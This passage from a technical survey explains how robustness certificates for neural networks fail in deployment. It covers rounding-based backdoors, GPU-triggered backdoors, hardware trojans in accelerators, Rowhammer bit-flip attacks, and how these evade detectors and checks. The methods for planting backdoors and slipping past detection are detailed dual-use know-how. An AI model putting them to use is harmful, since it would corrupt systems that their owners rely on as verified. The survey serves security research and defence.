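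They used these gaps to build backdoors. The simplest uses a neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, so its output depends on the floating-point precision. They added such neurons to a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, so that the neurons' output determines whether the network behaves normally. One version had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision, and another had the reverse. Accuracy falls this low because the backdoor changes the predicted class, so nearly all the remaining correct answers are on images that the original network got wrong.

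Three other backdoors depend on the order of addition. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Changing the batch size alone could set off a backdoor. On a GPU with PyTorch, their Order1 network had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent with one image per batch and 98.11 per cent with ten. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images.

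| Backdoor | Environments in which it was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One of the two number formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | None |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | None of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers get these results because an interval widens only where the verifier's own calculation rounds. Order1 contains sums like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which round when the verifier adds from left to right, so the interval widens enough to include the harmful value. Order3 adds 512 ones, then a very large number, then subtracts that number. The verifier adds these from left to right without rounding, so its interval contains only 512. A chip that adds the large number first loses all the ones to rounding and gets 0, which activates the backdoor.

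Order3 was never active in any environment that Szász and colleagues tried, so it shows a gap in the verifiers but not an attack on a running machine. They argue that verifiers should still catch it, because listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard. The precision backdoor is stronger evidence, since people routinely move networks between number formats. An accuracy test on the machine where the network will run would expose it, but an attacker could choose a payload that affects fewer images.

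### Backdoors triggered by the choice of GPU

The backdoor of Szász and colleagues adds neurons with enormous weights, which a suspicious buyer might notice. Möller and colleagues used less conspicuous changes to make a network label one chosen image differently on two GPUs. They first adjusted the weights until the two leading classes were almost tied on that image, penalizing large changes from the original weights. Then they made 256 slightly different copies of the network and looked for one on which the two GPUs gave different labels for the image. In half of the copies they reordered the weights in a way that would leave the output the same in exact arithmetic, and in the other half they flipped five bits in the weights. They repeated the process up to six times.

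They tried this on three common image classifiers and five Nvidia devices, with 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of devices. They report success rates above 94 per cent for all pairs but an A100 and a partitioned A100 running the ResNet-18 network, which produced identical bits and so left the attacker no difference to exploit. The 94 per cent figure is slightly overstated, because one of the classifiers, a vision transformer, averaged 94 per cent with a spread of 6 points, so some pairs must have been lower. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original accuracy.

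An attacker can also single out one GPU, so that the model mislabels the image on that GPU but labels it correctly on the others. This worked in at least 90 per cent of trials for most combinations, but in only 64 to 69 per cent for the vision transformer on three of the GPUs. Adding more target images made the attack harder, because the attacker has to create a near-tie for each one without damaging the rest of the network. Success stayed above 50 per cent for up to four images and then fell too low to be useful.

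Möller and colleagues tested several defences:

| Defence | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Adding noise to the input | Little effect from very small noise; success fell rapidly once the noise exceeded about 1,000 times the smallest step between floating-point numbers |
| Changing the batch size | Unreliable; success ranged from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero |
| Running a single-precision network partly in 16-bit arithmetic | About 10 to 25 per cent of backdoors still worked |
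| One further training step on clean images | At most 6 per cent still worked |

They recommend further training, which moves the decision boundary away from its carefully chosen position. It also changes the network, so any certificate would have to be computed again.

None of these networks had a certificate, and the attack would probably not defeat a good one. The attack creates a near-tie between the top classes on the target image, so a certifier that measures the top class's lead would return a tiny radius or no certificate.

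### Running the network in a known order

Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they say interval methods would become practically sound if the environment were deterministic and the verifier exactly followed the environment's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. They expect that real environments will often be random, which would rule this out.

More recent work suggests that randomness is the smaller part of the problem. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models repeatedly on Nvidia GPUs and got identical bits whenever the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Different cards of the same GPU model also produced identical bits. The exception, which affected some models with weights stored as integers, was a kernel in which threads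 add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

A verifier can use a repeatable order only if it is known, and GPU makers do not publish all of it. Researchers have recovered much of it by experiment. *Hawkeye* reconstructs the arithmetic of the matrix units in one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, predicts the exact bits that several Nvidia GPUs produce. Yang and colleagues reproduced the matrix multiplication of Nvidia's closed-source library bit for bit. They also wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels are guaranteed to give the same bits.

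Fixing the order of operations slows computation. Yang and colleagues cite speed losses of about 20 per cent for matrix multiplication whose results don't depend on batch size, although their own compiler brought 19 of 27 kernels to within 10 per cent of their unrestricted speed. Exact addition makes the order irrelevant but takes several times the work. A certificate for one order of operations would cover only the environment it was made for, so the owner would have to check it again after updates and changes of hardware or batch size. Yang and colleagues note that even a driver update can change the bits of the result.

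Recording the environment also makes it harder for an operator to blame any discrepancy on rounding. Cankaya points out that this excuse gives the operator plausible deniability, which could also hide tampering.

### Bounds that hold for any order

Instead of following one order, a certifier can allow for the largest error that any order could cause. In the classifier with the added 2^24, each of the four additions can be off by at most 1, whatever their order, so the total error is at most about 4. That error can lower the true score below the 12 that the chip reports for (3, 2), and it can do the same again at an altered input. The certified radius becomes

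(12 − 4 − 4)/5 = 0.8,

which no longer covers the misclassified input 2.36 away. The extra constants made the guarantee weaker, but it is now true for the deployed model.

Murray computes such a bound for a whole network, layer by layer. The method multiplies the rounding error from one layer by the most the next layer can magnify it, then adds the new errors made there. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The bound holds for every order in which a layer might add its products. The resulting certifier rejected all the known counterexamples and certified no test images for the manipulated networks at the normal radii. It should do the same for networks with the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, whose large weights would also make the allowance for error enormous.

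The loss in certified images varies greatly between tasks. The table shows the share of test images certified in single precision at each network's normal radius. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision before deployment and used the measured values to tighten the bound.

| Images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
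| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

In a 16-bit format the method certified nothing, because the allowance for rounding exceeded every margin. This is a serious limit because many large networks run in 16 bits. The theory also assumes standard rounding after each operation and does not cover fused operations or special-purpose hardware. For instance, the matrix units that Cankaya emulated cut off low-order digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, so a bound for them would need a different error model.

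Other sound methods have had more trouble. Murray compared the new certifier with ERAN, an established tool that accounts for floating-point error, and found that ERAN's single-precision version certified almost nothing on four of five networks. Another approach avoids bounds and analyses the network's code exactly as the machine would run it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports how general-purpose program verifiers did on 912 such problems. In one set of runs, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another, CBMC, solved 371 but got 121 wrong.

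When the only problem is rounding in the certifier, the repair takes less work. Jin and colleagues recalculated the radius of their random linear classifiers with interval arithmetic and reported the lower limit, and their attack then failed every time. Rounding can also undermine the noise that differential privacy relies on, and that problem needs separate repairs.

### Fixed-point networks

Jia and Rinard suggested avoiding floating-point numbers altogether. A fixed-point number is a whole number of equal steps, such as hundredths, so 4.8 becomes 480 and 0.4 becomes 40. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits, and the order makes no difference. The chip still rounds after multiplications, but the step size is constant, so the error has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness. Fixed-point arithmetic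 is also simpler to analyse. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* explains that each digit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the digits in that position and a carry, whereas floating-point addition has to align the two numbers first.

The main drawback is the limited range. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* describes the compromise between range, precision and the risk of overflow, where a total becomes too large for the format. Many designs clamp such a total to the largest value available, which makes the result depend on the order of operations again. If the limit is 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when the chip adds first and 100 when it subtracts first. A verifier must therefore either prove that no intermediate total can overflow or model the clamping. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization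 Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) derives sound error bounds that treat rounding and clamping together, for networks built from the simple neurons described earlier.

Most networks start out in floating point, and converting one to fixed point changes its weights, so the converted network needs its own certificate. An attacker can also exploit the conversion. Möller and colleagues cite earlier backdoors that stay inactive until the user converts the network to a lower precision.

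## Hidden circuits in accelerators

The rounding attacks work on chips that behave as their makers intended, while the designer of a hardware trojan can choose the error and when it appears. The numbers in a network's calculation travel along wires inside the chip. A trojan needs a connection to a few of those wires to detect its trigger, and another further along to replace a number. The stored weights and the software that loads them can stay unchanged, so an inspector can approve both and still get wrong answers from the machine.

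### Recognising one chosen image

Clements and Lao published one of the first trojans for neural networks in 2018. Their attacker knows the whole network but has no training or test data. The attacker chooses one image as the trigger and one layer as the place for the trojan, and then:

1. runs the image through the network and records the values that enter the chosen layer;
2. finds the neurons in that layer with the most influence on the final scores, and changes their outputs until the network gives a wrong answer;
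3. adds a circuit that makes the same changes whenever it recognises the recorded values.

The attacker needs to change very few neurons. On a handwritten-digit classifier, altering about two of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer (0.03 per cent) was enough on average to make the network misread the chosen image as some other digit. Forcing a particular wrong digit took about 23 neurons. The attack succeeded on at least 95 per cent of trigger images in every setting, including on a classifier of small colour photographs.

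Someone who inspected the weights would find them unchanged, and the infected network gave the same predictions as the clean one on all the test images. But Clements and Lao only simulated the trojan in software. They used the number of altered neurons as a proxy for hardware overhead and did not measure area or power. *HAMLOCK* criticises this kind of circuit for having to compare many values at once, which could make it large. The trojan also recognises one particular image, so it would not reliably respond to a sticker that appears in many different photographs.

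### Replacing weights inside the chip

The trojan of Warnecke and colleagues does respond to a patch on different photographs. They infected a commercial accelerator, Xilinx's deep learning processing unit, running on an FPGA board. The accelerator fetches weights in blocks from memory it shares with an ordinary processor, and each fetch instruction contains the address of a block. The trojan compares this address with a short list. If it finds a match, it replaces some lines of the incoming block with lines from its own small memory before the chip multiplies with those weights.

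The network then uses the replacement weights for every image. The attacker chooses them so that the answer changes only when a patch covering 6.25 per cent of the image appears on a stop sign, which the network classifies as a right-of-way sign. The circuit only has to detect an address, because the altered network detects the patch.

Because the trojan has little memory, Warnecke and colleagues looked for a backdoor that needs as few changed weights as possible. They retrained the last layer of a copy of the network, using 30 of their own photographs of stop signs, and penalised changes to the weights. Their first penalty counted the changes but ignored their size. With this penalty, changing two or three weights was enough, but the new values were so extreme that converting the network to the accelerator's 8-bit format changed more than 43,000 other weights. A penalty on the total size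 of the changes avoided this, and changing seven weights gave a success rate of 90 per cent before conversion.

The backdoor was weaker on the actual accelerator. With 30 changed weights, the accelerator classified 78.15 per cent of the patched stop signs as right-of-way signs, and changing more weights raised this only to about 83 per cent. Accuracy on clean images was about 94 per cent. The untampered network scored 94.49 per cent on the same accelerator, down from 97.43 per cent before conversion, so a customer would probably attribute the lower accuracy to the conversion. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 per cent and added no delay.

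Because the weights change only inside the accelerator, the stored model would still match its cryptographic checksum, and programs that scan networks for backdoors would examine an unaltered copy. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's answers with those of the same 8-bit network run in software. This could reveal a discrepancy if some inputs contain the patch, but it would not show the cause. Shuffling the order in which the weights reach the chip would prevent the trojan from locating the weights it is meant to change, but the owner would still not know it was there.

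In their demonstration, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement weights by reprogramming the FPGA, which its owner can do at any time. A chip with fixed circuitry would need a hidden way to load them after manufacture, which they didn't build.

### Splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, modifies the network to simplify the trojan's task. In the simplest version, the attacker sets one first-layer neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside a 3-by-3-pixel patch. The attacker then matches the remaining weights to the patch, so that the patch produces a high total, and adjusts the bias so that ordinary images produce a negative total. The sign of the total then shows whether the patch is present.

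The trojan reads the sign, a single bit. When the patch is present, a second circuit adds a constant to the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen class. Adding 3 to a binary exponent multiplies the number by 8, so a small constant is enough to make that score the highest. A second version, designed to evade a defender who examines the first layer, uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers and triggers the payload only if all three have unusually large exponents.

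The table gives the results for each set of images. Success means that a patched image received the attacker's chosen class.

| Images | Largest loss of accuracy on clean images | Success without the infected chip | Success with it, one neuron | Success with it, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.4 points | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs | 1.0 points | Up to 0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
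| Small colour photographs | 1.8 points | Up to 0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2.8 points | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

An inspector who tests the model without the chip therefore sees slightly lower accuracy and no sign of a backdoor, even on images with the patch. *HAMLOCK* reports how six detection tools did against this attack and against DFBA, a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights and was also designed to be hard to find. Neural Cleanse and MNTD scan a model for signs of tampering, while the other four look for images that contain a trigger.

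| Detector | What it can see | Against DFBA | Against HAMLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The model | Never detected it | Never detected it |
| MNTD | The model | Never detected it | Never detected it |
| IBD-PSC | The model and each input | Flagged 100% of triggered images and 0.6–10% of clean ones | Flagged 0.2–27% of triggered images and about as many clean ones |
| TED | The model and each input | Flagged 81–99.8% of triggered images and 6–8% of clean ones | Flagged 4–8% of triggered images and about as many clean ones |
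| STRIP | Inputs and outputs only | Little better than chance | About chance |
| BBCaL | Inputs and outputs only | About chance | About chance |

Moving half of the backdoor into hardware made a difference against only two of the six detection tools, IBD-PSC and TED. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that detectors catch the same patch almost every time when an attacker plants it by an ordinary method, but this is true only of those two. Both require access to the network's internals, so the experiment ran them on the model without the chip. Without the chip, the model labels patched images correctly, so there is no misclassification to detect. STRIP and BBCaL also failed on a simulated complete system, in which the patched images did get wrong labels.

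The backdoor survived several kinds of fine-tuning and pruning (deleting neurons that contribute little). The one-neuron version still worked every time, and the three-neuron version at least 89.5 per cent of the time. In one test, the defender also had some patched images with their correct labels. The model already classified such images correctly, so there was no error for training to correct by changing the neuron.

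Simply comparing weights could work better in some cases. *HAMLOCK* considers a customer who trains a clean network and gives it to a dishonest manufacturer, who then alters the weights. The customer could compare the device's weights with the originals, but only if the device lets its owner read them back, which *HAMLOCK* assumes is impractical.

The added circuits are tiny. On a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, they would occupy 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, whatever the size of the network.

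| Accelerator | Added area | Added power, one neuron | Added power, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| For VGG-16 | 0.08–0.10% | 1.14% | 3.39% |
| For LeNet | 0.05–0.06% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| For ResNet-18 | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% | 0.01% |

The power figures for VGG-16 are higher because that accelerator is very small by design and uses only 0.7 milliwatts. All these numbers are estimates from chip-design software, because nobody manufactured the chip. *HAMLOCK* calls the trojan undetectable but includes no hardware detection tests. It argues that ordinary variation between chips would hide such small differences, which is plausible for power measurements but does not apply to a microscope image of the circuit.

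### Waiting for a number of runs

A trojan can also activate regardless of the input. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacks FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design with separate circuitry for each layer. The attacker could be a rogue developer or anyone else who can change part of the compiler. The altered compiler adds a counter to the last layer's circuit. When the counter reaches a set number, the circuit raises one class's score, lowers it, or swaps the scores of two classes. It does this either once each time the counter reaches that number or on every run from then on.

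FINN checks the generated circuit by comparing its output with the original network's. But it tries only one input and resets the circuit for each check, so a trojan's run counter never gets past the first run. Any trojan that waits until at least the second run will pass.

Ahmed and colleagues set the counter to 5 and ran the test images on a real FPGA board:

| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on small colour photographs |
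|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | Every fifth run | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise the score of class 3 | Every run from the fifth | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth run | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | Every run from the fifth | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | Every fifth run | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower the score of class 3 | Every run from the fifth | 84.33% | 78.84% |

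In the strongest setting, the digit classifier labels every image a 3, so it is correct only for the tenth or so of images that show a 3. If it does this on every fifth run, the expected accuracy is four fifths of 92.96 plus one fifth of 10.12, or 76.4 per cent, close to the measured figure.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the damage with an accuracy test on the board, so such a test would have exposed most of these versions. They note that an attacker could set the counter's target higher, although they did not test this. The photograph classifier handles about 2,000 images a second, so a test with 10,000 images takes about five seconds. A counter set to 10 million would take about 84 minutes of continuous use to reach its target. The attacker would have to allow for restarts, which would presumably reset the counter.

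Inspecting the trained network would reveal nothing, because Ahmed and colleagues did not change its weights or structure. The malicious instructions are in the circuit description that the compiler writes, where a careful reader could find them. The trojan also takes up more space than the other designs. It increased logic by up to 6.7 per cent and storage elements by up to 7.5 per cent on the digit classifier, and by up to 2.5 and 4.0 per cent on the larger photograph classifier. A customer could notice the increase by compiling the same network with a clean copy of FINN and comparing the two circuits. Speed fell by at most 3.5 per cent. Power measurements did not help detect the trojan, because most of the infected versions used slightly less power than the clean one.

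### Attacks through chip locks and power use

A foundry can create a similar backdoor without adding any circuitry if the designer has locked the chip. Logic locking protects a design from being copied by making part of the circuit depend on a secret key. With a wrong key, that part gives wrong results for certain values. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dishonest foundry that makes extra chips, activates them with a wrong key chosen so that the errors mostly affect one class of images, and sells them on the grey market.

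In simulations of the largest network, a well-chosen wrong key lowered accuracy on the target class by 74 percentage points and on the other classes by an average of 1.7. Comparing the chip with its design would reveal no difference, because the chip contains the circuit the designer ordered. An accuracy test would probably catch this attack, because the trigger is a whole class of ordinary images. With ten equally common classes, overall accuracy would drop by about 9 points. Xu and colleagues also had little control over which wrong answers the network gave. When they tried to steer the images towards a particular class, its share rose by only 1.15 points on average.

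A payload can also leak secrets without changing the network's answers. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) covers chips modelled on the brain and chips that compute inside their memory. It describes a trojan that switches off selected parts of such a chip, so that changes in power use reveal more than 90 per cent of the network's weights. This too was a simulation, and the survey notes that trojans in these chips have been studied less than other attacks. If the network was trained with differential privacy, leaking the weights alone would not break that guarantee, which holds even if the owner publishes them. The leaked weights could still help an attacker who needs a copy of the network to design a payload.

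### What the payload does to a certificate

None of these studies tested a certified model, so we can only infer how their trojans would affect a certificate. The simplest case is a trojan that counts runs, like the earlier payload that reversed the linear classifier's score on the thousandth run. On the fifth run, Ahmed and colleagues' chip labels an unaltered image of a 7 as a 3, so any certificate for that image is false for this chip.

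A patched image may lie outside the certified radius. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a colour image changes 27 numbers. If each can change by up to 1, the patch can move the image a straight-line distance of up to √27, or about 5.2. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 around the clean photograph does not cover an image that far away, so the wrong answer does not contradict it.

But a user may also ask for a certificate for the patched photograph. In *HAMLOCK*, the inspected model still classifies a stop sign with the patch as a stop sign, and the certifier may well prove that it classifies all neighbouring images the same way. The infected chip outputs the attacker's class for that photograph, so the certificate is false for the deployed model.

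The certifier analyses a backdoor in the weights along with the rest of the network, so a certificate for a patched stop sign could correctly prove that the network classifies it, and all inputs near it, as a speed limit sign. An auditor who looked at the certified label would see the error, whereas with HAMLOCK the certified label is correct.

The chip of Warnecke and colleagues always runs the network with replaced weights. It classifies clean images almost as accurately as before, but the distance from each image to the decision boundary may have changed, and nobody has calculated a radius for the new weights. The existing certificates are therefore no longer proven, even for photographs without a patch, although many of them may still be true.

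If the certifier also runs on the infected chip, it can produce convincing certificates for wrong answers. In randomised smoothing, the certified radius grows with the share of noisy copies of the input that get the same answer. The payload that outputs "3" on every run would make all the copies agree, so the certifier would report the largest radius it can. If the payload acts only on every fifth run, about a fifth of the copies would be classified as 3, so a correct answer would usually get a smaller radius than it should.

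Clements and Lao suggested that training a network to resist small input changes might make a trojan large enough to detect, because the attacker would have to alter more neurons. They did not test this. Such training seems unlikely to help against a payload that changes the final scores, as in HAMLOCK and FINN-Tro, because no later layer can absorb the change.

### Is this a realistic attack?

One objection is that very few people can add a circuit to someone else's chip, and attackers have easier ways to make a network misbehave, such as planting mislabelled training images or offering a backdoored model for download. The results in *HAMLOCK* partly support this objection. Four of the six detectors did little or nothing against a backdoor that was entirely in the weights, so an attacker whose victim relies on those four gains almost nothing from tampering with the chip.

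The trojan becomes worth the attacker's effort when the victim is more careful. Training a network on trusted data, certifying it and checking its signature before every use blocks the easier attacks, but none of these precautions protects the chip. People who go to the trouble of obtaining a mathematical guarantee are more likely than most to take them. Whether anyone would attack these people through the hardware also depends on what the system controls, and Warnecke and colleagues mention military and aerospace uses.

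Some of these attacks also need less unusual access than the objection suggests. Warnecke and colleagues' attacker needs access twice, but HAMLOCK needs only one dishonest manufacturer that handles both the model and the chip. Having one manufacturer handle both is normal for small specialised devices, though HAMLOCK excludes general-purpose GPUs from its threat model. FINN-Tro needs only a compromised compiler and doesn't involve a foundry, so it is closer to an ordinary attack on software suppliers.

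*HAMLOCK* argues that the threat is practical partly because backdoors in silicon have been documented, and it cites two cases. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA. Its manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having designed any feature that bypasses users' security and said the researchers had described a factory testing facility. Hidden access could be dangerous whatever its purpose, but the case is not clear evidence that anyone planted it to do harm. In 2019, researchers showed that they could defeat Cisco's secure boot system, which is meant to stop a device from starting with altered software, by modifying the configuration of an FPGA. This was an exploitable security flaw, and it does not show that a supplier had hidden a trojan in the product.

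The best-known allegation is Bloomberg's 2018 report that China had tiny components planted in Supermicro servers, giving outsiders a way in. The Israeli news site ynet recalls the allegation in a report on chip smuggling, *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* ("What isn't Nvidia telling?"). Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's account. Even if it were true, the extra parts would be on a circuit board, where they are easier to see than a few gates inside a chip.

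According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*, a Chinese agency alleged in July 2025 that Nvidia's H20, an AI accelerator, contained backdoors. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The dispute was about whether someone could track the chips or shut them down remotely, not about circuits that change a network's answers. Sharma, in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026, notes that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

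None of these cases is a confirmed trojan in a machine-learning accelerator, and *HAMLOCK* acknowledges that there are no widespread reports of such incidents. The lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a more visible attack. A successful trojan looks like an occasional misclassification, which networks also produce without tampering, and few owners have the equipment to examine a chip. But the lack of a confirmed case also leaves no basis for estimating how common such trojans are. The experiments show only that a capable supplier could build one, at least on an FPGA, the type of chip that Warnecke and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues used.

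The research is moving beyond image classifiers. Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that he expects its method of monitoring neurons to work for language models on specialised chips, and that his group is developing such attacks. For defence, he recommends examining the manufactured silicon and monitoring the network's internal behaviour while it runs. That monitoring would be reliable only if its data didn't come solely from the infected chip.

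## Flipped bits in memory

An attacker who had no part in making a chip can still change the numbers it works with, because a running network's weights are stored as bits in ordinary memory. A robustness certificate is a theorem about f(x; θ) for one particular set of weights and biases θ. If someone flips a stored bit and changes θ to θ′, the machine computes f(x; θ′) instead. The circuits still multiply and add correctly, but the proof doesn't apply to the network defined by θ′.

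### The effect of one bit

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the usual 8-bit format for whole numbers, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit changes 5 to 4, while flipping the first adds −128 and changes it to −123.

A flipped bit can change a floating-point number far more. The bfloat16 format, which many large networks use, has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits, and it stores the exponent with 127 added. Since 0.5 is 2^−1, its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 11111110, or 254, so the number becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, and the same flip multiplies nearly any weight in that range by 2^128.

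The earlier classifier with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 shows what this does to a certificate. Suppose a machine stores the three constants as 8-bit whole numbers:

| Flipped bit | Weights and bias | Score for (3, 2) | Class | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, −5 | 12 | A | 2.4 |
| The bit worth 4 in the second weight | 3, 0, −5 | 4 | A | 1.33 |
| The top bit of the first weight | −125, 4, −5 | −372 | B | 2.97, for the wrong class |

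In the last row, the machine gives the wrong class for the certified input. The fault in the middle row is harder to notice because the machine still puts (3, 2) in class A, so a test on that input passes. But the input (1.6, 2), which is 1.4 away and well inside the certified radius of 2.4, now has a score of 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, which is class B.

Recalculating the radius from the weights in memory would give 1.33 instead of 2.4, which would reveal the change. But a user who first computed a certificate after the flip would have no earlier radius to compare it with. In the last row, that user would get a valid proof that the model assigns every input within 2.97 of (3, 2) to class B.

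### How Rowhammer works

Attackers can flip bits with a laser or a voltage drop, but Rowhammer needs only a program that runs on the same machine. Most computer memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the machine refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading data opens a whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program opens one row thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit.

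*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. The attacker opens only rows in their own program's memory and never touches the victim's data. Manufacturing imperfections determine which cells can flip, so the attacker first searches their own memory for weak cells, then releases that memory so that the system reuses it for the victim's weights.

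Chip makers responded with target row refresh, a circuit in the memory that tracks which rows programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers get round it by also opening many decoy rows, which keeps the circuit from tracking the row used in the attack.

### Attacks that destroy accuracy

In 2019 Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan showed that an attacker can destroy a neural network's accuracy by flipping a few well-chosen bits. They searched for the most harmful bits using the network's gradients, which measure how much its error changes with each weight. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an image classifier cut its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, whereas flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point.

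GPUHammer brought such attacks to graphics processors. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They placed the weights of five common image classifiers, stored in a 16-bit floating-point format, on the memory cells where bits had flipped. Flipping the top bit of a single weight's exponent lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent.

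Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits how far one flip can move a weight, and researchers have long treated this as partial protection. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that this protection doesn't cover the whole network, because networks with 8-bit weights usually keep a few small sets of numbers, such as the biases, in 32 bits. In six convolutional networks, the squared change in the scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of weights. An attacker can find the biases from the network's structure alone, and flipping almost any bit in them is enough for the attack.

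On a real computer with up-to-date software and target row refresh, this attack reduced four language models to a median score of 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. They normally scored between 56 and 63 per cent. Abumandour and colleagues also tested a defence that compares the network's answers with those of a second, smaller network. The defence flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs after the attack but could not restore the correct answers.

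Owners who check answers at all will almost certainly notice damage on this scale. Such an attack can disable a system, but it is a poor way to mislead someone who relies on a certificate, because the system soon looks untrustworthy.

### Backdoors from flipped bits

A backdoor must leave the model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, so the choice of bits matters more. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two early designs needed 84 and 12 flips in a small image classifier, and that a 2025 attack called OneFlip needs one. One flip can be enough because the attacker can design the trigger to suit it. The attacker finds a neuron that ordinary images barely activate and flips a bit that greatly increases the neuron's influence on one class. A small pattern of pixels that strongly activates the neuron then makes the classifier choose that class.

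Many of these designs assume the attacker can flip any bit, but Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable. The weak cells are in different places on every chip. Hammering also flips bits the attacker didn't choose, and one stray flip in an exponent can ruin the network and expose the attack.

ROBBIN starts from the flips a particular chip allows. The attacker maps the chip's weak cells and works out which part of the network to place on which piece of memory, taking into account every flip that hammering would cause there. The attacker accepts a placement only if it makes the trigger work more often and keeps accuracy above a set minimum. On three DDR4 chips and two image classifiers, the trigger worked on close to 90 per cent of images, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83 per cent.

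Classifiers of these types usually score above 90 per cent on these images, so the owner could notice such a large loss, but only by measuring accuracy again after deployment. The attacker has to know the weights, share the machine with the victim and have time to map its memory. Roy and colleagues consider the attack most realistic against services that run the same model on the same machine for a long time. Inspecting the model before deployment won't reveal the backdoor, because it isn't there yet.

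*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) uses a hardware fault, rather than a picture, to trigger a backdoor. The paper assumes that someone has already planted the backdoor in the weights, for instance through the supply chain. An attacker standing near the device then uses an electromagnetic pulse or a brief voltage disturbance to change numbers in the middle of the calculation. The network has been trained to respond to these changes by outputting the attacker's chosen class.

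Hommes and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a common type of microcontroller that was classifying digits and small colour photographs. The input is a normal image, so defences that search images for a trigger have nothing to find. The researchers could adapt some defences to catch the attack, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault. Comparing the weights with the supplier's copy would not help either, since the backdoor is in both and the pulse changes no stored weight. A certificate that is correct for the model and the photograph would still not hold for the device during the pulse.

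### Taking over the GPU

Three attacks from 2026 target the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. Flipping the right bit there can let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other people's model weights. The attacker may then be able to reach the computer's main memory too.

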